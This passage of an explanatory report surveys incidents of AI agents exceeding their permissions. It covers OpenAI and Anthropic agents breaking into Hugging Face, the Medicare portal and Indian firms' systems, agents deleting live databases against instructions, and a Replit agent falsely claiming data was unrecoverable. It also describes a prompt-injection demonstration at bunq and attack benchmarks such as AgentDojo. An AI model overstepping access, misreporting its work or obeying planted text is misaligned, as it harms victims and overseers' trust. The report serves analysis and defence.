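METR found over 100 solutions in its tests that it considered cheating and kept the most interesting after a quick review, so the 25 cases do not show that more than half of overreaching agents also deceive. The large share of cases from Anthropic also does not show that Claude misbehaves more than its rivals, because Anthropic published enough detail for METR to include its cases. A company that published nothing would not appear in the public part of the list. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

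The list also has few cases from the customer's side. All 24 public cases come from the developers' own documents, so they exclude accounts like Lemkin's and Crane's. The list is good evidence that capable models sometimes knowingly cross a user's limits, but it is little help in estimating how often a business should expect this.

### Test runs that reached real organisations

In 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic also entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's models ran their own code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. OpenAI told ITPro for *OpenAI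 and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into three organisations' systems. At one they took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude also published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, including one at a second organisation, a security company. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Unlike in the Replit and PocketOS cases, the victims had not deployed the agents or given them any access. The models were also doing hacking exercises, not the work customers usually give agents, such as handling invoices or code.

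### Careless permissions or misaligned models?

Some people who study these cases say that agents make mistakes, as all software does, and blame the damage on whoever gave the agents too much access and no way to undo an action. Others say that the models are misaligned, meaning that they are disposed to act in ways their developers and users do not want, and that better permissions only hide this fault.

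The PocketOS case is the best evidence for the first reading, because another Railway customer had made the same kind of mistake eleven days earlier. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, the customer describes deleting the volume with the live data while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. The post does not mention an agent. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletions made this way were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway's interface was therefore dangerous to anyone who used it in a hurry.

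Permissions do not explain why the agent used the token. The person in the forum meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas PocketOS's agent had no instruction to delete anything and looked for a key in a file outside its task. In its written explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it misjudged the consequences, but it also used access that nobody had given it for that job.

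An agent's later explanation of its actions is much weaker evidence than the commands it ran, although Crane treats this one as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing." A model writes such explanations after the event, in reply to an accusing question, and may describe a plausible motive instead of the real cause. Replit's agent said it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing, but it also said, falsely, that the database could not be recovered.

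The Replit case shows faults in both the system's design and the agent's behaviour. Using one database for testing and live use was a serious design fault, and Replit's first remedy was to split it. But the agent also made changes more than once despite an explicit instruction not to. Lemkin complained that, before the deletion, it had been covering up bugs with invented data and reports. This is his description of the output, and the agent may have produced false reports through error, but separating the databases would not prevent false reports in either case.

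Meta's case provides the least evidence about the model. The agent posted an answer without approval, possibly because it disregarded its limits, its instructions were unclear, or its tool posted by default. The company's access controls more easily explain the exposure that followed, since one employee's change was enough to open systems to people without clearance.

In July Anthropic thought its own test runs were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. In September it revised this view and called the behaviour misaligned. It found that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

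The reassessment rests partly on experiments that distinguish between the two explanations. Anthropic took the record of a test run, changed the evidence shown to the model at a chosen point, and reran the model from there. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so better information would have helped. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real had little effect on Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so a lack of information cannot fully explain its actions.

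Training may explain why obstacles lead agents to cause damage. Axios reports that during one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and some were rewarded for it. An agent with that habit would be more likely to respond to a mismatched credential by looking for another way in. This could have caused the PocketOS incident, but OpenAI's finding concerns its own models, and Crane's agent ran on an Anthropic model.

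Anthropic considers the behaviour in its tests unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for the break-ins but less reassuring about recklessness in general, since deleting a customer's storage to fix a credential error also puts finishing the task ahead of avoiding harm. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

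Other evidence for misalignment comes from simulations. In a later set, Anthropic and its research fellows saw leading models secretly change code, help users commit fraud and coach people to disclose confidential information. The researchers call these behaviours early warning signs and state that they were not real-world incidents. The simulations show what models can do under pressure that researchers designed, so they are weaker evidence than a single well-documented case from a customer's own system.

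Such documentation is scarce. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that existing reporting processes do not collect enough of the information investigators need, such as the user's prompts, to explain why an agent caused harm. Lemkin and Crane published extracts that suited a public complaint, and Meta has kept its report internal. Nobody outside those companies can rerun the agents from just before the mistake, as Anthropic did with its own agents.

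Whether an agent was careless or misaligned has limited bearing on what a business should fix first. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletion would have saved PocketOS's data in either case. A deletion delay would not have helped Meta, because restoring the old permissions cannot undo the exposure once someone without clearance has read a record.

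## Can an agent move money without its owner's consent?

Railway could give its customers 48 hours to undo a deletion because the data stayed on its own machines. A payment goes to someone else, who may move the money on within minutes, so the check on the owner's consent has to come before the money leaves. An agent makes that check harder because it can use a valid login to make a payment its owner never wanted, in a form the bank has no reason to question.

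### From the instruction to the bank

Suppose the clerk asks an agent to check a supplier's invoice for €4,000 and pay it if it is right. The clerk doesn't give the account number or the payment date, or say what to do if the supplier has sent two invoices. The agent fills these gaps from the email and the company's records, then turns the request into a payment with a recipient, an amount and a date.

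The agent needs a credential the bank accepts before it can submit the payment. If it uses the customer's own username and password, the login looks to the bank like the customer's. An access token is safer because the bank can restrict it, for example to reading balances. For purchases, the agent may instead use a card number, or a credential a card network has issued for agents.

The bank checks the credential and the balance, and usually whether the payment looks odd for this customer. It can't compare the payment with the clerk's request because it never received that request.

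An agent can make a payment its owner didn't consent to if hidden text deceives it, or if it misreads the request and pays both invoices. A credential with wider permission than the clerk intended lets a deceived or mistaken agent lose more money, though the credential moves none by itself. An agent that can pay only this supplier, up to a total of €5,000, cannot lose more than that, whatever it reads.

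Even an honest and competent agent may make a payment that the customer has not approved, because a customer can approve an instruction without approving the payment that results. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, raises the question of how the deterministic requirements of payment law can apply to AI systems that are not deterministic. A customer who approves a standing order knows what will happen each month, but an agent that receives the same instruction twice may make two different payments.

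### Personal agents in US bank accounts

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 22 October 2026, in *Scoop*, that major US banks were finding outside AI agents in their customers' accounts. The story relies mainly on unnamed sources. It calls the agents "unauthorized", which in most cases means that the bank had not approved them, although the customer had.

In these cases, a customer gives an agent a username and password to carry out a task. Most banks' guidelines require account holders to log in themselves, so the customer breaks the bank's rules even though the agent is doing what the customer wants. Mills told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, 2026) that this explains "a lot of cases". No money has moved without consent, but the agent has far too much access, since a password that lets it look up a balance usually lets it make transfers as well. The Consumer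 Bankers Association, a trade group for US banks, says customers who hand over their passwords may also lose some legal protection against unauthorised payments.

Other cases may involve agents that went beyond their instructions. Some banks tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the user. The evidence for this is weaker because banks often cannot tell whether a customer directed the activity, a difficulty one executive described to Axios. If an agent contacts a call centre to dispute a fee, for example, the bank sees the contact but not any instruction the customer may have given.

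Mills documents no financial loss from either kind of case. EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) adds that Axios did not say which of the banks it named knew of unauthorised access, and that Reuters had not confirmed the story. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although Axios's sources say the bank has begun blocking outside agents. Both accounts can be true, because an agent that a customer has given access to is not rogue. Password sharing is plausible because it requires no malfunction or attack, but the reports of agents exceeding their instructions remain unconfirmed.

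JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are also restricting agents. According to EconoTimes, JPMorgan has blocked some of the credential-sharing services that let agents move money. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it. This would let agents see a customer's transactions but not make any, much like the budgeting program Quicken. Bankers told Axios that customers will want to use agents and that some middle ground is necessary. Read-only access is a sensible compromise because it prevents an agent that misreads its instructions from making a wrong payment.

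### The two-cent transfer at bunq

An assistant that can only read an account can still help a thief. The Dutch digital bank bunq has more than 20 million customers and offers an AI assistant in its app. Vissers and Van hamme, of the security company Blue41, sent a €0.02 transfer with planted text in its description to an account used in the test. When the account holder asked for recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the transfer along with the others, and the model treated the description as an instruction.

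The assistant then displayed a message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. This was phishing, in which a criminal poses as a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or other secrets. Customers often learn to distrust such requests in emails, but this one appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions.

The assistant already had safeguards against planted instructions. Filters easily catch crude attempts, but the researchers' text resembled ordinary transaction data and became dangerous only when the assistant used it to write an answer. A filter that checks each description separately can therefore miss it.

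In the demonstration, the assistant did not transfer any money, and Vissers and Van hamme report no victim. The sender had no access to the customer's device, and the attack could not start until the customer asked a question that made the assistant read the transfer. A thief would have gained nothing unless the customer then believed the message and acted on it. A thief who obtained the customer's login might have been able to make payments later, depending on the bank's other checks.

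Blue41 and bunq discussed several remedies, including showing the assistant less text written by strangers, restricting the links in its answers and monitoring it for unusual output. They then confirmed that bunq's changes had fixed the flaw. Hiding transaction descriptions can make the assistant less useful, since a customer who asks which transfer was for the rent may need it to read them. Blue41 published the work as a case study and so has an interest in showing the work's value, but its warning that the risk grows with the assistant's abilities is sound. If an assistant could make payments without confirmation, similar text might produce a transfer instead of a message.

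### Outside agents on Binance

US banks restrict outside agents, but Binance's Agent OS lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade cryptocurrency and use other financial services on a customer's account. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, notes that the platform has no built-in loss limits. Customers have to control the risk by setting limits on a subaccount, a separate part of the account with its own balance. The entry classifies the launch as a hazard rather than an incident because the coverage mentions no harm. The October theft from Binance was separate and began with stolen employee credentials.

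Consent is harder to define for trading than for paying an invoice, because a customer who tells an agent to trade approves the activity but not each trade. If the agent buys a coin and the price halves, the customer has lost money on a trade that their permission covered. The account record could look identical if a planted web page had deceived the agent into buying the coin.

A subaccount limits the damage in both cases. If the customer puts $500 in it and the agent can neither borrow nor reach the rest of the account, the agent can lose at most $500. But it can lose all of that without exceeding its permission, and the customer has to set the limit before the agent starts trading.

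### Six banks and the shopping agents

Shopping agents also involve a seller. On 22 September 2026, six banks (Bank of America, Capital One, ING, NatWest, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank) published principles for "agentic commerce", in which an AI agent chooses and buys products for a customer. The banks said the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

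The banks reported that customers were keen on the technology but feared that an agent might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam. Customers didn't know who would help them if something went wrong. The banks warned about agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, and about agents that steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества*, adds that criminals could impersonate agents or sellers, and that sellers could face a surge of disputed payments.

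These warnings are about what could happen, and the press accounts report no losses from them. Use of shopping agents is still small but growing quickly. The British retailer John Lewis said that searches from AI agents had risen from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, though searches don't always lead to purchases. The banks also have a commercial interest, since they would lose card payments if agents directed shoppers elsewhere.

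The banks want sellers and customers to know when an agent is involved in a transaction, and they want a record that investigators can check afterwards. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) lists what the record would contain: the customer's request, the authority the customer granted, and events before and after the payment. For the clerk's payment, such a record would show the request behind the transfer, which the bank does not otherwise see.

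The Reuters report names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as companies that promote chatbots for shopping, but includes no reply from them to the banks. Google had already launched a technical standard for these payments, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and OpenAI had launched another, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, with the payments company Stripe, according to Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*. Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment companies were moving ahead with the technology when the banks made their call.

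The protocols address only part of the banks' complaint. They can help show what a shopper approved, but they can't stop an agent that doesn't use them from typing a card number into a website.

### How payment schemes record consent

Payment schemes for agents try to record the customer's permission in a form that other companies can check. They rely mainly on a signed mandate, a digital statement of what the customer has authorised. The customer's device signs the mandate with a secret key it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and verification fails if somebody changes €40 to €400 in the mandate. Mastercard is working with Google on a version called Verifiable Intent, which creates a tamper-resistant record of the customer's authorisation and is compatible with AP2.

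Mastercard says a customer can consent either by being present when the payment happens or by authorising a specific payment beforehand. The wording of the mandate's conditions matters more when the customer authorises the payment in advance, because the customer has to rely on those conditions rather than seeing the actual product, seller and price at the time of payment.

Suppose a mandate contains a list of permitted sellers $S$, a limit per payment $L$ and a limit on total spending $T$. If the agent has already spent $x$, a new payment of $a$ to seller $s$ passes only if

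$$s \in S,\qquad a \le L,\qquad x + a \le T.$$

The limit on the total, $T$, is easy to overlook. If the per-payment limit $L$ is €5,000 and there is no $T$, an agent that wrongly pays twelve invoices from a permitted supplier can spend up to €60,000 without any payment breaking the rules. If $T$ is also €5,000, the agent can spend at most €5,000 in total.

Limits on total spending will matter more if agents begin to make many small payments. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* describes Mastercard's plans for agents to buy services from one another through very large numbers of tiny, almost instant payments. Nobody can approve thousands of such payments one at a time, so customers would give their consent almost entirely by setting limits at the start.

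The table compares the main controls against the three ways consent can fail.

| Control | Deceived agent | Misread instruction | Permission too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate | Stops payments outside its terms, if someone checks them | Same; also helps show who made the error | Makes the customer state the terms |
| Spending limit | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Narrows the amount |
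| Merchant restriction | Blocks unlisted recipients | Catches a wrong seller but not a wrong product | Narrows the recipients |
| Customer's confirmation | Works if the customer sees the true details | Works if the customer notices the error | Leaves the agent less to decide alone |

A spending limit is the most dependable of these because it doesn't require anyone to work out why the agent made a mistake. Mastercard cites a viral TikTok video in which someone manipulates a shopping agent into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. The video is weak evidence of how often this happens. A $20 limit on groceries would have blocked the payment whether the agent had been manipulated or had misread the price, but it would not prevent smaller overcharges, such as $19 for a $4 loaf.

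Misread instructions often produce payments that are within the spending limit but still wrong. Trusted Agents, a newsletter about purchases by agents, describes an agent that substitutes two products in an order, one of them outside what the customer allowed. Under current systems both substitutions go through, and when the customer disputes the charge two weeks later, nobody can reconstruct what the agent had permission to do. With a mandate, a signed record of that permission, the unapproved substitution would trigger a request to the customer's phone while the rest of the order went ahead. This works only if the mandate includes the customer's preferences. If the customer cares about an ingredient but mentioned only the brand and the price, a substitute with the wrong ingredient could pass every check.

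A signature also can't correct an earlier error. If the customer signs a mandate after reading only the agent's mistaken summary, the record will be authentic but will show approval of a purchase the customer never meant to make.

Merchant restrictions protect the owner only if the seller is genuine. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that the scam-detection service Ask Silver found fraudulent websites posing as established British retailers among ChatGPT's recommended shopping results. A deceived agent could pay such a site without exceeding its spending limit. The magazine argues that most protocols focus on whether the seller can trust the buyer's agent, and much less on whether the buyer can trust the seller. PayPal, for example, automatically enrolled millions of existing merchants for sales through AI products, treating their membership as a sign of legitimacy. This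 is quicker than vetting each seller again, but it carries over any mistakes in PayPal's earlier checks.

In a company, the person who signs a mandate may not have the authority to spend the money. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can already allocate liability for agents' payments, but that organisations lack a practical way to prove delegated authority and enforce their own rules. A clerk's signature may prove that the clerk approved a €4,000 payment, but the supplier's bank can't tell from it whether the company lets clerks approve more than €1,000. This gap is real, although GLEIF has a stake in the diagnosis because it works on identity systems.

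There is little evidence yet of how well these schemes resist attack. Mastercard says that banks across Europe have completed live purchases by agents that customers approved with a passkey, a login method that uses a secret key on the customer's device instead of a password. The purchases took place under controlled conditions on Priceless.com, a site that Mastercard runs. They show that the payment system can process an agent's purchase, but not what happens when a seller tries to cheat the agent.

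The schemes also protect only the payments that pass through them. When a customer gives an agent a banking password, as in most of the cases Axios described, the bank receives no mandate and has no stated limit to enforce. It has to guess from account activity whether the customer wanted the payment.

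## What has happened in government and healthcare?

In June 2026, an AI agent built by OpenAI broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance system, Medicare. Services Australia did not notice the break-in. OpenAI told the agency 83 days later, in an email that staff did not see until the following day.

### The Medicare statistics portal

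The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where the public can look up figures such as Medicare spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman.

The internal agent, which lacked the safeguards OpenAI usually builds into its public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body that publishes health statistics. At around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian Eastern time, it moved on to the Medicare portal, got in and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was still 18 June in the United States, which is probably why some reports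 give that date.

The agent needed no account or password. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the portal's public interface. Programmers have known about this kind of fault for decades, and the automated check at Nx had a similar fault.

This was overreach, because no attacker was involved and the agent went far beyond a request for research. The incident is confirmed, as the developer and the government have acknowledged it. But Services Australia had not given the agent any access, so it had no permissions to narrow or revoke and could have prevented the break-in only by fixing the website.

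This case is in one respect more worrying than the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, because of the task the agent was given. Few customers ask for a cyberattack, but a journalist or health economist might well ask an agent to research medical spending. The case is weak evidence of how a public version of ChatGPT would behave, because the safeguards were missing, but it shows that an agent can break into a real system even when nobody has given it a hacking exercise.

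### What the agent reached

OpenAI's email to Services Australia contains the most detailed public description of the incident. The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also wrote a small test file to the server and read it back. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or set up continuing access.

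The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

Press accounts differ on how sensitive the portal's contents were. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information, but adds that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* describes the contents as non-sensitive statistics. "Non-public" is the safer term, because a server's settings can be confidential without being about any person.

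Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, writes that the model accessed non-public Medicare statistics, whereas OpenAI's email mentions program files and settings. The difference could matter because unpublished statistics can identify someone if they are detailed enough, such as when only one person in a small town has had a rare operation. None of these accounts reports that the agent retrieved figures that detailed.

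A more serious conflict concerns whether the agent accessed credentials. OpenAI reported in its email no evidence that the agent had accessed any, but the technology news site iTnews published a report titled *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*. A password or key stored in the portal's settings might open other systems, so an intruder could reach sensitive systems through a website whose own contents are harmless. Albanese said there had been no "broader compromises" to the country's network, which is compatible with the iTnews report if the agent saw a credential and did not use it.

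### Eighty-three days

OpenAI found the intrusion in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 29 days later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, when it emailed an address that the agency keeps for security tip-offs from the public.

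The agency's cybersecurity team found the email at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend, staff began to verify whether the flaw was real, and Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other executives "an initial heads-up". Staff confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

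The way OpenAI reported the incident may have added to the delay. Its email concerned a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for reporting weaknesses, and Services Australia began by testing whether the weakness existed, which was a reasonable response to a tip-off. But the email also described what the model had already done on the server, so it was notice of a break-in too, and a faster reader might have escalated it that day. Still, the nine days that passed inside the government were far fewer than the 83 that passed before OpenAI wrote to it.

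Albanese made the breach public about two weeks after the email. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried OpenAI might announce it first. According to Smalley and Greig, Albanese objected to how late the warning came and to OpenAI's reliance on a generic inbox.

### OpenAI's explanation

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI wrote, "We are sorry and working to do better in the future." It said it had waited because it needed time to investigate and wanted to give the government a full account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the apology before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information".

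One good reason to wait is that an early warning can be wrong and cause needless alarm, but here the wait may not have made the warning much more accurate. If iTnews is right about the credentials, OpenAI's email was wrong on an important point after four weeks of investigation. With an earlier warning, Services Australia could have sooner closed the flaw, which was open to anyone who found it.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon called the break-in "not super-sophisticated". A criminal could also have used such a simple method, so the description is less reassuring than Kwon presumably intended. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. This is good advice, though it is also convenient for OpenAI, whose agent had just broken into a website.

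OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and serves its agents saved copies of web pages instead. That should prevent a repeat of this incident, since an agent cannot use a saved page to send instructions to the original server. The measure would be harder to apply to a customer's agent, which often needs a live connection to book, pay or file something. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff, but nobody outside the company has published a test of that claim.

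Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to look for old cases, using around 7,000 dedicated processors and AI models to help search about 50 petabytes of data. The review covers testing back to November 2025. By early October the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare break-in "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

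### Other government websites

The Medicare portal was one of several Australian sites involved. Smalley and Greig also name the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health. They add that OpenAI had not considered a fourth case, involving the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, serious enough to disclose because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". A week later, Information Age reported that at least five federal and state websites were involved.

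OpenAI's view of the institute's case fits the timeline, in which the agent failed to get the non-public data it sought there. The failed attempt caused the institute no loss, but as evidence about the agent it matters almost as much as success an hour or so before or after would, because the agent responded to one blocked route by trying another. A company that records only its agent's successful attempts would miss half of that pattern. Smalley and Greig report another failed attempt over the summer, on the US Department of Education's website.

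The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the June break-in the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. The victim did not notice the break-in, so earlier ones may also have gone undetected.

The Australian government set up a task force and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. It also began to review its own IT and cybersecurity systems and to consider whether the break-in violated Australian law. OpenAI promised a local response team and money to improve cyber defences. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none.

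### CERT-In's disclosure

India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, described a wider set of cases on 15 October. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), which draws on reports in TechCrunch and The Hindu, quotes the agency as saying it had received "multiple voluntary disclosures from AI model providers". The providers' models had reached Indian organisations' live systems during research and evaluation on the open internet. CERT-In said the agents had gone beyond what their assigned tasks authorised.

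In the Indian cases, the agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material. In that respect these cases are worse than the Medicare one, where the government does not believe personal information was involved. Far less detail about them is public, however. CERT-In did not name the AI companies or the organisations, so outsiders cannot tell whether any victim was a hospital or a government department, or how many people's data the agents read.

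The agents also gained access in different ways. The Medicare agent exploited a flaw in a website, whereas the agents in India used cloud accounts with too many permissions, and credentials and connection settings that people had left exposed in application settings and public code. Kanchwala lists the same causes in *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission*. PocketOS's agent had likewise found a token in a file unrelated to its task. An organisation can reduce this risk without knowing anything about AI by searching its own code for exposed keys and replacing them, which also protects it from human thieves.

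These cases also count as overreach. The keys were exposed, but there is no report that a criminal took them or directed the agents. The agents were still not entitled to the data, because finding a key in public code does not give permission to use it. CERT-In treated the access as unauthorised.

None of the affected organisations detected the access, and each incident came to light only when the provider disclosed it after an internal review, according to *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026), a report from the news agency PTI published by Deccan Chronicle. According to The Hindu, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, CERT-In's own search for such behaviour also played a part. The published accounts are too brief to establish whether the agency prompted the providers to look or found supporting evidence afterwards.

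CERT-In rated its advisory "critical", according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). The rating shows how urgently the agency wanted organisations to act, not the extent of the damage, about which CERT-In has published little.

### When a public body runs the agent

The agents in Australia belonged to OpenAI, and those in India to several AI companies. Neither disclosure concerns an agent that a government had deployed for its own work, so neither is evidence of how such agents perform. The European Commission's loss of data through the Trivy scanner is not evidence of this either, because the scanner was ordinary software rather than an AI agent.

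An agency that deployed its own agent would face a different problem from the one Services Australia had. Suppose a benefits office lets an agent read applications, look up claimants' records and update them. The office can limit the damage in advance because it chooses what the agent can access. But it has also authorised the agent to change records, and it must accept documents from anyone who applies. A hidden instruction in one application could then affect another person's claim.

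The public cannot easily avoid such a system. Someone who distrusts a bank's assistant can move to another bank, but a claimant has only one benefits office, and most Australians have to deal with Medicare. A wrongly stopped payment may leave the claimant without rent money while officials work out what happened. The office therefore needs a person who can restore the payment quickly, before anyone has established whether the agent was manipulated or made a mistake.

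Public bodies also have to answer for their failures in ways that private companies often do not. In Australia, a senator's request led to the release of messages between officials, which revealed the unread email. The government's side of the Medicare case is therefore unusually well documented, but OpenAI's is less so because the tabled messages do not include a full record of what the agent did.

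### What is different about patients

The Medicare agent is not known to have read a patient's record or affected anyone's treatment. The portal belonged to a health system but held statistics. An agent inside a hospital could do much more harm, because its job would require access to patients, or at least to the records their doctors rely on.

Suppose a hospital's agent reads referral letters from outside clinics, updates patients' records and drafts prescriptions for a doctor to sign. A thief who steals the agent's token can read whatever the agent can. The hospital can cancel the token, but it cannot reverse the harm as a bank can by cancelling a stolen card and refunding the money. The patient's diagnosis stays the same, and an employer who has learned of a history of addiction still knows about it. Some of this information, such as a diagnosis of an inherited disease, also concerns relatives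 and can remain sensitive for decades.

Changes to a patient's record can be more dangerous than leaks. A hidden instruction in a referral letter might lead an AI agent to remove an allergy from the patient's file. The agent could also do this without an attacker, for example by merging the records of two patients who share a name. Either way, the next doctor sees an ordinary record in the hospital's own system and has little reason to doubt it. If the patient then takes a drug they are allergic to, restoring the database does not undo the harm, whereas a company can sometimes recover a payment it made because of a false record.

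Read-only access gives less protection in a hospital than in a bank. An agent that can only read may still summarise a patient's letter for a doctor. If the summary omits an allergy, the doctor may prescribe the wrong drug, even though the agent has changed nothing in the record and sent nothing out of the hospital. The doctor can catch the error by reading the letter, but busy doctors would use the agent largely to avoid doing so.

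Turning the agent off is not always safe either. A shop can suspend its purchasing agent for a day with little disruption, but if a hospital depends on its agent to sort urgent referrals, a sudden shutdown could delay care unless staff can still do the work by hand. Hospitals have to plan for this before they connect the agent, because they may learn of a compromise at night or, as Services Australia did, on a Friday afternoon.

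Researchers can measure some of these dangers without exposing patients to them by planting text in an invented case and counting how often a medical model misses a tumour or recommends an unsafe drug. Such experiments demonstrate that an attack can work, but the share of bad answers is not the share of patients who would come to harm. If, for example, planted text produced a dangerous prescription in 60% of trials and pharmacists caught nine in ten of these, about 6% of attacked cases would lead to a dangerous prescription reaching a patient. That figure would apply only where an attacker had managed to get text into the patient's file, and a laboratory trial does not measure how often that happens.

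The trial's percentage shows only a weakness in the model's advice, because the model answered questions about a fictional patient and had no prescription to change. A test of a clinical agent would have to include the record system, the permissions and the doctor's approval step, because each of these can stop an error or let it through. To confirm a real incident, investigators would need the hospital's logs of what the agent read and wrote, and a record of what the patient was then given.

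## How often do attacks on agents succeed in tests?

In tests that Anthropic published in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 followed none of the planted instructions while writing code but more than one in six while operating a computer through its screen, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Researchers call the share of attack attempts that make an agent do what the attacker wants the attack success rate. It depends on the model, the agent's task, the attacker's skill and how the test defines success.

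### Building a test

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether the clerk's agent would pay a stranger. The researcher sets up a simulated office with a fake mailbox, a small accounting database and a payment tool that moves no real money. The agent's task is to pay a supplier's €4,000 invoice, but the email with the invoice also contains a planted instruction to pay someone else.

When the agent finishes, a program checks the payment records. A payment to the stranger means the attack succeeded, and a payment of €4,000 to the supplier means the agent did its job. The researcher also runs the task without the planted instruction to learn how often the agent normally completes it.

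An agent that refused to open any email would have an attack success rate of zero, so measuring only the attack would reward a useless agent. The attack and the agent's task can also both succeed or both fail. If the agent pays both the stranger and the supplier, the attack has worked, but the clerk may not notice because the supplier has been paid. If it pays neither, the company has lost nothing, but the supplier is still waiting, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to cause disruption.

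*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a test of this kind that researchers still use, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's four simulated settings (an office suite, a bank, a travel-booking service and a Slack workspace) and counts more than 900 combinations of legitimate and malicious tasks. For example, a user might ask for a summary of unread emails, while planted text directs the agent to send calendar events to an outside server. The planted text appears where a stranger's words normally would, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent sent the data or transferred the money.

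AgentDojo also gives the agent each malicious task as if the user had asked for it. This helps to show whether an agent that failed to carry out an attack resisted it or couldn't do the task. Without this check, a weak model can look safer than a strong one because it is unable to do what the attacker wants, such as sending calendar events.

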